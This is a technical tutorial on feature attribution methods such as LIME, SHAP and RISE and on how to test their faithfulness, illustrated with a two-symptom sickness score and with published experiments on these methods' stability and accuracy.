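# LIME, SHAP and RISE: Feature Attribution and Tests of Its Faithfulness

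## What a feature attribution says about a prediction

A feature attribution explains one prediction by a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input a number that represents that part's role in the prediction. For example, if a model reads a patient's record and predicts flu, an attribution might give positive numbers to "sneeze" and "headache" and a negative number to "no fatigue", which counts against flu. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used this example to introduce LIME, a method that computes attributions for any classifier by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. For images, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed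 a method of the same name that repeatedly hides random parts of a picture and records the model's output each time.

Feature attributions are most clearly useful when a model makes a strange mistake. Petsiuk and colleagues gave ResNet50, a popular image classifier, a photograph of several sheep, and it predicted that the picture also contained a cow. Their attribution for "cow" put the weight on the one black sheep. They suspect that the training data contained few black sheep. This is a guess, because the attribution only shows where the evidence is in the picture, not how the model came to treat it as evidence.

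### Scores, features and masks

LIME, RISE and the general form of SHAP treat the model as a black box. They only need to run it on inputs, usually many times, and read its outputs. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), a method for image networks, needs access to the inside of the network. It uses the activations of a late layer (the values its units take for this image) and the gradients of the output with respect to them (how fast the output would change as those values change). It gets both from one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

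A feature attribution has to explain a single number, the model score. An image classifier gives a probability to each of many classes, so someone must first choose which class to explain. For one photograph, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21, and Ribeiro and colleagues computed a separate explanation for each. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which makes the model's confusion between the two guitars understandable.

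A feature is a part of the input that receives its own number, such as a word, an image patch or a column of a table. Features need not be the units the model calculates with. A text classifier may first turn every word into a long vector, but the attribution gives a number to each word because numbers for the vector's entries would mean nothing to a reader. The choice of features can limit what an attribution explains. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain the label, because the sepia is in every patch.

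A mask is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features are kept and which are removed. Two features allow four masks, twenty allow more than a million, and *d* features allow 2<sup>*d*</sup>. The model's scores under all these masks fully describe how its output depends on which features are present, but with many features there are too many scores for a person to read. An attribution replaces those 2<sup>*d*</sup> scores with *d* numbers, so it must leave out some of the information they contain.

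*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) characterises 26 explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and RISE, by three choices: how the method removes features, what model behaviour it examines (such as the score itself or the model's error against the true label), and how it summarises the results. Removal is a serious difficulty for photographs, because blacking out a patch only replaces it with black pixels, which are still input to the model. The summary step causes problems even where removal is easy, as a very small model shows.

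### A model with four possible scores

Lundberg and Lee use a model that computes a sickness score from two symptoms. The score is higher when a patient has only one of them than when the patient has both:

| Fever | Cough | Mask | Sickness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | (0, 0) | 0 |
| yes | no | (1, 0) | 5 |
| no | yes | (0, 1) | 5 |
| yes | yes | (1, 1) | 2 |

The patient has both symptoms, so the score to explain is 2. Removing a symptom is straightforward here, because a patient without a cough is an ordinary input.

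The simplest attribution removes one feature at a time and notes how far the score falls. Write *D* for the set of all features and *v*(*S*) for the score when only the features in *S* remain. Feature *i* then receives

$$a_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

Without the fever, the patient has only a cough, and the score is 5. The fever therefore gets 2 − 5 = −3, and the cough gets −3 by the same calculation. The two attributions sum to −6, although the score rises by 2 between a patient with no symptoms and a patient with both.

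Each −3 is correct, because the model's score rises by 3 when one symptom is removed and the other is left. Neither comparison includes the patient with no symptoms, so the two numbers need not add up to the difference between that patient's score and this one's. It is a mistake to read them as shares of the score. A reader who did so would conclude that fever and cough each protect the patient, and that without both the score would rise to 2 + 6 = 8, when the model actually gives 0.

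One can also start with no symptoms and add one feature alone. Fever then gets 5 − 0 = 5, cough also gets 5, and the sum is 10. Every attribution has changed sign, although the model and the patient are the same. If the model added a fixed number of points for each symptom, removing and adding would give the same numbers. They differ here because the symptoms interact, so the effect of fever on the score depends on whether the patient also has a cough. Covert and colleagues observe that both procedures ignore interactions because they make only one comparison per feature. The Shapley value averages over both kinds of comparison so that the attributions add up to the total change.

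One-at-a-time removal also goes wrong when features can stand in for each other. If the last row of the table were changed so that a patient with both symptoms also scored 5, removing either symptom would change nothing. Both attributions would be 0, even though the score would be 5 points above that of a healthy patient. Covert and colleagues warn of this for groups of correlated features. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment with product reviews. They trained classifiers that used at most ten words in any review, so they knew which words each classifier relied on. They then tried to recover those words with a greedy procedure that removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. The procedure did substantially worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted words. Their explanation is that changing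 one feature often has no effect on a decision tree's prediction.

One-at-a-time removal is still useful. It needs only one extra run of the model per feature, and it measures exactly what someone needs to know if they can change only one thing about an input. But most people who ask which features mattered have a broader question in mind.

These attributions also apply only to one patient. For another patient, with a fever and no cough, removing the fever lowers the score from 5 to 0, so the fever gets +5 instead of −3. An attribution is local in that it explains the prediction for a single input, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues also require local fidelity, which means that the explanation matches how the model behaves near the input. This requires some measure of how close another input is. A method that blanks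 out half of a photograph still explains one prediction, but the pictures it compares may not be close to the original.

The starting point of a comparison can matter as much as its direction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs. When both inputs equal 1, the score is 1. If the reference point sets both inputs to 0, each feature receives one half. If it sets the first input to 1 and the second to 0, the second feature receives the whole score and the first receives nothing. Both answers are correct for their reference points. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to publish those assumptions along with the heatmap or ranking. For the sickness score, this would take one line: fever gets −3, compared with the same patient with the cough but no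 fever.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Anyone can check an attribution for two symptoms against the table, but nobody can do this for a photograph, so it is tempting to judge that explanation by how sensible it looks.

Software usually displays an image attribution as a heatmap, a coloured overlay that is strongest on the patches with the largest numbers. Suppose a model gives "cow" a high score for a photograph of a cow in a field, and the heatmap highlights the cow. A viewer may find this convincing because they would have pointed to the same place. But if the model used the grass instead, the heatmap is plausible without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects what the model does to reach its prediction.

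The example is fairly realistic. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) show the output of a commercial image recogniser for three photographs of cows. For the one taken on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. The other two showed cows by the sea. For one, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", and for the other, its closest label was "mammal". Three photographs are weak evidence, but they also tested how new surroundings affected a classifier of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. It mislabelled 19% of new images from its training locations and 41% of images from locations it had never seen, although these were in the same region and had a similar mix of animals.

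*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a reason to expect such failures. If most cows in the training data stand on grassland, a model can get the label right by detecting grass. But a model that often relies on backgrounds may not have done so for a particular photograph. Finding out requires testing the model, for example by removing the grass from the photograph and leaving the cow.

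Human judgement cannot replace such a test. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation was faithful, they would not need the explanation. Human-drawn outlines have the same weakness. Suppose an evaluator counts a heatmap as correct when its brightest point falls inside a box drawn around a cow. A heatmap that highlights the cow will pass even if the model relied on the grass, and one that highlights the grass will fail even if the model did rely on it. Petsiuk and colleagues raise this objection themselves, with grass and cows as their example.

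An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

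The sickness score comes from a study in which Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the score of 2 between fever and cough, then compared the most common answer with the output of several methods. They assumed that a good explanation should agree with people who understand the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg list their paper among those that conflate plausibility with faithfulness. The model was simple enough to understand completely, though, so participants did not have to guess how it worked. The study is evidence about which division of credit people find natural, but it cannot show that this division describes the model better than −3 and −3 do, because each division summarises the same four scores in a different way.

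Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's "reasoning process", but a black-box method observes only the model's scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore concludes that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. For attributions, the natural proxy is the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others. If the claim is true, erasing the parts that supposedly matter most should change the model's decision.

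### What the name RISE covers

Petsiuk and colleagues devised two tests on this principle for grading explanations, called deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from the image, most important first, and tracks the score as it falls. Insertion restores them in the same order and tracks the score as it rises. The same paper introduced RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), a method for making explanations. Because RISE is in the paper's title, people often use the name loosely for both the method and the tests.

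Both tests work on heatmaps from any source. Petsiuk and colleagues used them to grade LIME and Grad-CAM as well as their own method, RISE, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines them as a general way to rank attribution methods. A developer can also use RISE without running either test.

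## Fitting a simple model around one input: LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many more comparisons than one-at-a-time removal. It repeatedly removes random groups of features from an input, records the model's score each time and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of the features that remain, and its weights are the attribution. It is called a surrogate because it imitates the explained model near that input, though it may be badly wrong elsewhere.

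LIME relies on most curves being almost straight over a short enough stretch. A spam filter may respond to words in a complicated way across all emails but still behave much like a weighted sum when only a few words of one email change. A LIME explanation is therefore only as good as this approximation, and it also depends on which altered inputs count as close to the original.

### The objective and the algorithm

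Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation ξ(*x*) of an input *x* as the surrogate that solves

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here *f* is the model, *f*(*x*) is its score for the input, and *g* is a candidate surrogate from a family *G* of simple models, such as linear models or decision trees. The proximity function π<sub>*x*</sub> gives more weight to altered inputs that are closer to *x*. The loss *L* measures how far *g* is from *f* on the altered inputs, and the penalty Ω(*g*) grows with the complexity of *g*. For a decision tree, Ω could be the depth of the tree. Without the penalty, the best surrogate might have hundreds of weights, too many for a person to understand.

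Ribeiro and colleagues use linear surrogates of the form *g*(*z*′) = *w* · *z*′, where *z*′ is a mask and *w* contains one weight per feature. The software also fits a constant term. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$L(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{(z,\,z')\in Z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

*Z* is the set of samples, each made up of a mask *z*′ and the altered input *z* it produces. The distance *D* is cosine distance for text, which depends on the angle between two vectors, and Euclidean distance for images. The function π<sub>*x*</sub> is an exponential kernel of width σ. It gives an altered input at distance σ a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ a weight of about 0.02. A small width restricts the fit to the closest inputs, while a very large one makes all samples count almost equally.

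The penalty Ω is zero if at most *K* of the weights differ from zero, and infinite otherwise. To find the best surrogate exactly, LIME would have to try every set of *K* features. With 100 features and *K* = 10, there are more than 17 trillion such sets. Ribeiro and colleagues use an approximation instead:

1. Draw *N* random masks. The number of features to keep is itself random.
2. Build the altered input for each mask and run the model on it.
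3. Compute the weight of each sample with the kernel.
4. Choose *K* features with the Lasso, a form of linear regression that adds a penalty for the total absolute size of the weights.
5. Discard the other features and refit the remaining *K* weights by least squares.

In step 4, a heavy penalty forces every weight to zero. As the penalty gets lighter, features enter the fit, and LIME takes the first *K*. The Lasso penalty also shrinks the weights of the features it selects, so step 5 refits them to restore their size.

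Most of LIME's computing time goes to running the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by the Inception image network took about 10 minutes.

### Words, superpixels and table columns

For text, each distinct word in the document is a feature, and a mask lists which words to keep. LIME returns at most *K* words, each with a weight.

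LIME first divides a photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default settings of the public software. The software creates 1,000 new versions of the photograph, keeping or removing each patch with equal probability and filling each removed patch with its own average colour. It then skips the Lasso step and fits all the weights at once by ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild penalty on large weights. Users typically see the five patches with the largest positive weights.

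Most of these pictures are not very close to the original, because about half of their patches are missing. If a share *t* of the patches is missing, the weight of the picture is

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t}\,)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where ν is the kernel width in the software's notation. The default is 0.25, which is also the default in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020). With this width, a picture with half its patches missing has about half the weight of the intact photograph. The fit therefore mostly reflects how the model scores heavily damaged pictures.

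Tables need a different approach, because an altered row must still have a value in every column. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the software divides each numerical column into four bins that contain equal shares of the training data. A feature is a statement such as "age is between 40 and 55". To create an altered row, the software picks a bin at random for each column and draws a value from it. The mask has a one wherever the new value falls in the same bin as the original. This ignores correlations between columns, so an altered row can combine an age of ten with thirty years of work experience.

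The bins also limit how precise the explanation can be. LIME gives two rows in the same bins the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently. It can give very different explanations for two nearly identical rows if a bin boundary falls between them.

The default neighbourhood for tables is also wide. Garreau and von Luxburg give the kernel width as √(0.75*d*) for *d* columns. Under their formula, a row that falls in a different bin from the explained row in every column still gets 51% of the weight of a row that matches it in all of them. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default as (3/4)√*d*, which would reduce the figure to 41%. With either width, a supposedly local explanation depends heavily on rows that have little in common with the one being explained.

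### Fitting the sickness score

The patient with fever and cough shows how much the kernel matters. There are only four masks, so LIME can query the model on all of them and no sampling noise remains. With equal weights on the four masks, the least-squares fit is

$$g = 2 + 1\cdot\text{fever} + 1\cdot\text{cough}.$$

This surrogate predicts a score of 4 for the patient, but the model gives 2. The fever coefficient of +1 is the average of fever's two effects, +5 without a cough and −3 with one.

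Now suppose the weights reflect closeness to the patient, with 1 for both symptoms, 1/2 for either symptom alone and 1/4 for neither. The comparison with a cough now counts twice as much as the one without. The fever coefficient becomes (−3 + ½ · 5) / (1 + ½) = −1/3, and by symmetry the cough coefficient is also −1/3.

| Mask (fever, cough) | Model score | Fit with equal weights | Fit with weights by closeness |
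|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 3.56 |
| (1, 0) | 5 | 3 | 3.22 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | 3 | 3.22 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 2.89 |

Changing only the kernel changed the sign of both attributions. More generally, if each removed symptom multiplies the weight by a factor *r*, both coefficients equal (5*r* − 3) / (1 + *r*). They are positive when *r* is above 0.6, zero at 0.6 and negative below it. As *r* approaches zero, they approach −3, the result of removing one symptom at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues left the kernel's width for the user to set. Lundberg and Lee later derived a kernel for which the fitted coefficients are Shapley values.

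Both fits are poor. The surrogate accounts for 11% of the variation in the four scores with equal weights, and for less than 2% of the weighted variation when masks closer to the input count more. A user who saw only the coefficients would not know that the fit was poor. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They propose estimating how well the surrogate fits the sampled inputs and showing the user that estimate, which would have revealed the poor fit here. Such a local loss is one way to measure an explanation's error.

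A surrogate can fit perfectly and still miss an effect that removing patches cannot reveal. For example, a model may label a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone. If the score stays the same whichever patches LIME removes, a surrogate with only a constant term fits every sample exactly, and all the attributions are zero.

### What the 2016 experiments tested

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on the two kinds of classifier on which they also tried greedy removal, both of which used at most ten words from each review. They had two datasets of 2,000 product reviews each, one for books and one for DVDs, and trained on 1,600 reviews from each. For each of the 400 test reviews, they computed recall, the share of the words the classifier used that also appeared in the explanation. With 15,000 samples and explanations of up to ten words, LIME achieved over 90% recall for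 both classifiers on both datasets.

This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words, because the correct answer came from the classifier rather than human opinion. However, the conditions were favourable, since the classifier used at most ten words and the surrogate could include ten. Recall also ignores the size and sign of the weights. Both fits of the sickness score would achieve 100% recall because both include fever and cough, even though their weights for these symptoms have opposite signs.

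Another experiment partly addressed this with simulated users. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly marked 25% of the features as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when they removed those features. The simulated user judged each prediction by removing the untrustworthy features from the explanation and checking whether the surrogate's prediction changed. LIME did better than the three alternatives for all four classifiers on both datasets. To do well, a method needed weights accurate enough to predict the effect of removing several words together.

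The experiments with people measured whether explanations helped them judge a model. In one, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course first saw ten predictions without explanations, including a husky on snow misclassified as a wolf and a wolf without snow misclassified as a husky. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations.

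| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The large change suggests that LIME can help people notice a shortcut. But no control group saw the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. The study also doesn't test faithfulness in general. The explanations correctly pointed to the snow for this classifier, but a method that highlighted the background of every photograph would have helped the subjects just as much.

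In a larger study, people without machine-learning expertise chose between two classifiers that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first, trained on the original data, had 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts but only 57.3% on a new collection of websites, partly because it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. The second, trained on cleaned data, had a lower accuracy on the posts, 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the websites. The researchers recruited 100 people for each type of explanation and asked which classifier would work better in the real world. People did well with either LIME or greedy explanations, and better with LIME. The explanations were useful because accuracy on the held-out posts would have led people to the wrong choice, but people can choose the better of two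 classifiers without every weight being right.

### Why the explanations vary

Running LIME twice on the same prediction can give different attributions because of estimation error, the gap between the attribution a method defines and the one it computes from a limited number of samples. Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to sampling noise because the kernel gives distant samples little weight, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

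Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, generated data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide the data into six regions. Within each region, three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region, selecting three features each time. The selected features varied between runs. In several regions, LIME tended to pick the features that separated the regions and miss the ones that determined the label locally. When they sampled ten times closer to a point in one of these regions, LIME recovered the three features that determined the label there.

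The result depends partly on how "local" is defined. The wider neighbourhood includes samples from other regions, where the separating features do affect the prediction, so LIME's explanation may be accurate for that neighbourhood. The random forest may also have learned something slightly different from the rule that generated the data.

Zhang and colleagues found much more stable explanations for a model that imitated COMPAS, a commercial system for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. LIME selected nearly the same features in 50 runs, and similar features for two different defendants, so they considered the explanations trustworthy. But stability alone doesn't make an explanation trustworthy, because a method that returned the same list for every input would be perfectly stable.

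More samples reduce the noise. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the weights for an image converge to fixed values that depend only on the model, the image and LIME's settings. Their theorem requires an impractical number of samples, which grows with the seventh power of the number of patches and includes a factor of *e*<sup>4/ν²</sup> that exceeds 10<sup>27</sup> at the default width ν. But this is a worst-case bound, and in their experiments with a handwritten digit, five runs of 1,000 samples each gave weights close to the theoretical values.

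A narrow kernel makes the noise worse. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports this finding from the paper that introduced GLIME, a variant of LIME. With a width of 0.25 in Ribeiro and colleagues' formula, an altered input at distance 1 gets a weight of about one ten-millionth. If most samples are that far away, a handful of closer ones determine the fit. Reducing the width therefore makes an explanation more local but less stable, unless the samples are also drawn closer to the input.

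The kernel width can also change LIME's weights when there is almost no noise. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a simplified version of LIME for tables. They proved that when the explained model is linear, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's coefficients, up to noise, and unused features get zero. But the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the kernel width. For the model 10*x*<sub>1</sub> − 10*x*<sub>2</sub>, a width of 1 gave weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the coefficients are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, only the second weight disappeared.

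In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg studied the default version and found that the width no longer affects the weights for a linear model, but the bins do. For an input in the middle of the data's range, changing from four bins to five reduced all ten of LIME's weights for a linear model to nearly zero. Each weight depends on the difference between the feature's average value in the input's bin and its average in the other bins. With five bins, the input falls in the central one, where these averages are the same.

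For a non-linear model of wine data, they also saw one weight change sign as they varied the width, as happens with the sickness score. They recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory, because very small widths push every weight towards zero. This advice is reasonable for getting stable weights, but a wide kernel makes the explanation less local.

For images, LIME's weights also depend on how the image is divided into superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui considered a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel receives a weight of 1. If it extends over *p* superpixels, each receives about 1/2<sup>*p*−1</sup>. With four superpixels, each weight falls to about 1/8, because the detector responds only when all four are present, and few of the sampled images include them all. The four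 weights sum to only about 1/2, so the shape appears less important even though the model and the image are the same.

### Attempts to make LIME more reliable

*Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists these problems with LIME: the width is hard to choose, results vary between runs, and the sampling ignores correlations. It also gives an example of a piecewise model in which LIME has difficulty detecting the locally important variables. Researchers have proposed many variants that change how LIME samples, which part of the model it approximates or what kind of surrogate it fits.

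Better sampling is the most direct remedy for noise. GLIME samples from a distribution concentrated near the input, so it wastes fewer samples on points that the kernel would ignore. *ITL-LIME* (2025) uses real examples from a related dataset to avoid relying entirely on random alterations. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, choose samples adaptively with a method called EAGLE. It fits a Bayesian linear surrogate, which gives each weight an estimate and a measure of uncertainty. It then picks the next altered inputs *z* by maximising

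$$\pi_x(z)\; z^{\top} V z,$$

where *V* is the covariance matrix that describes the current uncertainty about the weights. The first factor favours inputs near *x*, and the second favours those for which the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. In tests on two image datasets and four tables, EAGLE gave more reproducible explanations than GLIME and three other variants.

Chugh and colleagues also prove how many samples EAGLE needs for accurate weights, but the proof assumes that the model's scores are linear apart from random noise. The sickness score violates this assumption. LIME already uses every possible mask in that example, so better sampling could not show whether the coefficients should be +1 or −1/3. An uncertainty estimate helps in deciding whether to draw more samples, but low uncertainty does not mean that a linear surrogate is suitable.

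ABLE, a method by Khadka and colleagues, instead approximates the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another. If an input is far from this boundary, the samples around it may all belong to one class, and a surrogate fitted to them reveals little about what would change the prediction. ABLE starts from points near the input and moves each one across the boundary with an adversarial attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. A second attack moves it back. The resulting pairs of points lie close to the boundary on opposite sides, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to them. In tests on six datasets with three neural networks each, ABLE matched the model's behaviour best in 16 of the 18 combinations. It was the most stable in 12 and tied for most stable in 4.

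These are strong results, but ABLE measures something slightly different from LIME. Its weights describe what separates the two classes at the nearest part of the boundary. That helps someone who wants to know how a loan refusal could become an approval, but it doesn't show how the model's score changes around the applicant's current position.

Other variants replace the linear surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* introduces HF-LIME, which samples closer to the input and fits a regression model that can bend at several points. HF-LIME reproduced the original model near the input with significantly lower error than LIME on every dataset and classifier in the study. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses trees instead, arguing that a surrogate must be simple enough to read but flexible enough to follow the model's local decision boundary.

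More flexible surrogates can fit non-linearity, which better sampling can't fix, but they make the explanation more complicated. For the sickness score, adding a term for the combination of symptoms gives 5 · fever + 5 · cough − 8 · fever · cough, which reproduces all four scores exactly under any kernel. The explanation now has three numbers for two symptoms, and reducing it to one number per symptom requires deciding how to divide the −8 between them.

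## Dividing a prediction among features: Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value divides the −8 equally, so fever and cough each get 5 − 4 = 1. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 to share the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Sharing the profit is difficult because the same employee may add a lot to one team and little to another.

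In a feature attribution, features take the place of employees and the model score takes the place of profit. The value function gives the score *v*(*S*) for each set *S* of kept features. For the sickness score, it is the table of four scores. For most models, someone must first decide what removing a feature means. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values as the Shapley values when *v*(*S*) is the model's expected score given the features in *S*. In practice, they approximate this expected score with simpler averages.

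### Averaging over orders

One way to share out a score is to add the features one at a time and credit each with the change it causes. The credit then depends on the order:

| Order | Change when fever is added | Change when cough is added |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 − 0 = +5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Cough, then fever | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = +5 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

In both orders the changes add up to 2, because each step starts from the score where the previous step ended. The averages therefore also add up to 2. These averages, +1 for each symptom, are the Shapley values.

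With *d* features there are *d*! possible orders. If Pre<sub>*i*</sub>(π) is the set of features that come before feature *i* in the order π, the Shapley value of *i* is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(\pi))\bigr].$$

Many orders lead to the same comparison, because the change depends on which features came before *i* but not on their arrangement. Grouping these orders together gives a weighted sum over sets:

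$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here |*S*|! is the number of ways to arrange the features before *i*, and (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! is the number of ways to arrange those after it. With three features, adding *i* to nothing has a weight of 1/3, adding it to either of the other features alone has a weight of 1/6, and adding it to both has a weight of 1/3. Each set size therefore has the same total weight.

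*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) discusses a family of such averages with different weights, including the Banzhaf value, which gives every set the same weight. With two features the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value, but with more features they can differ. In the earlier example of a detector that returns 1 only when four superpixels are all present, each superpixel has a Banzhaf value of 1/8, roughly the weight LIME gives it. Its Shapley value is 1/4, because it comes last of the four in a quarter of the orders. The Shapley values add up to the detector's score of 1, compared with only 1/2 for the Banzhaf values.

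### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for the Shapley value is a uniqueness theorem. It concerns explanations of the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z'_i,$$

where *z*′ is a mask, as in LIME's linear surrogates. Lundberg and Lee then require three properties.

Local accuracy means that *g* matches the model's score for the explained input, so the constant φ<sub>0</sub> and the attributions must add up to that score. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input, such as a word that does not occur in the document, gets an attribution of zero. Consistency concerns what happens when the model changes. If a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. In symbols, for value functions *v* and *v*′ of the old and new models,

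$$v'(S\cup\{i\})-v'(S)\;\ge\; v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\ \text{ for all } S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi_i(v')\ge\phi_i(v).$$

Removing one symptom at a time violates local accuracy, because −3 and −3 do not add up to 2. According to the theorem, only Shapley values have all three properties.

The proof builds on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young, who also required symmetry, meaning that two features that make the same contribution to every set must get the same attribution. Lundberg and Lee consider this requirement redundant in their setting, but their theorem needs at least an unstated assumption that a method ignores the features' names. Suppose a method always added fever before cough, for any model. It would give them +5 and −3, which add up to 2. It would also be consistent, because each attribution is a single difference in the model's output and cannot fall when that difference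 rises. Only symmetry rules this method out. The unstated assumption is mild, since few people would want an explanation that depended on the order of the columns in a spreadsheet.

The theorem also assumes that the explanation is additive. With attributions of +1 and +1, the function *g* gives a score of 1 to a patient with only one symptom, but the model gives 5. Local accuracy makes *g* match the model for the patient with both symptoms, and the constant does the same for the patient with none, but the theorem doesn't require a match for the masks in between. If the model gave 50 instead of 5 for a single symptom, fever would contribute +50 or −48 depending on the order, and its Shapley value would still be +1.

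LIME's fit with equal weights has the same two coefficients but a constant of 2 instead of 0. It is wrong by 2 for every mask, which gives a total squared error of 16. The Shapley explanation is exact for two masks and wrong by 4 for the other two, which gives a total of 32. LIME's surrogate is therefore better for predicting the model's score for a random combination of symptoms, but the Shapley values are preferable for accounting for the whole difference between a healthy patient and this one.

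The value function must also be chosen before the theorem applies. Suppose that removing a symptom meant averaging the score over patients with and without it, and that all four combinations of symptoms were equally common. The score with both symptoms removed would then be 3, the average of the four scores, and the score with only fever kept would be 3.5. Each symptom's Shapley value would be −0.5 instead of +1. Both answers are unique for their value functions, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

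### The Shapley kernel

Lundberg and Lee's version of LIME's regression, whose coefficients are the Shapley values, uses squared error, no penalty for complexity, and the weights

$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)},$$

where |*z*′| is the number of features that the mask keeps. For the empty mask and the full mask, the formula divides by zero, so their weights are infinite and the fit must match the model exactly at both. In practice, software replaces these infinite weights with two constraints: φ<sub>0</sub> = *v*(∅), and the attributions must add up to *v*(*D*) − *v*(∅).

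For the sickness score, the constraints are φ<sub>0</sub> = 0 and φ<sub>fever</sub> + φ<sub>cough</sub> = 2. The two remaining masks keep one symptom each and have a weight of 1/2. Replacing φ<sub>cough</sub> with 2 − φ<sub>fever</sub> leaves the regression with one unknown:

$$\min_{\phi_{\text{fever}}}\ \tfrac12\,(5-\phi_{\text{fever}})^2+\tfrac12\,(3+\phi_{\text{fever}})^2.$$

The minimum is at φ<sub>fever</sub> = 1, which makes φ<sub>cough</sub> = 1 too.

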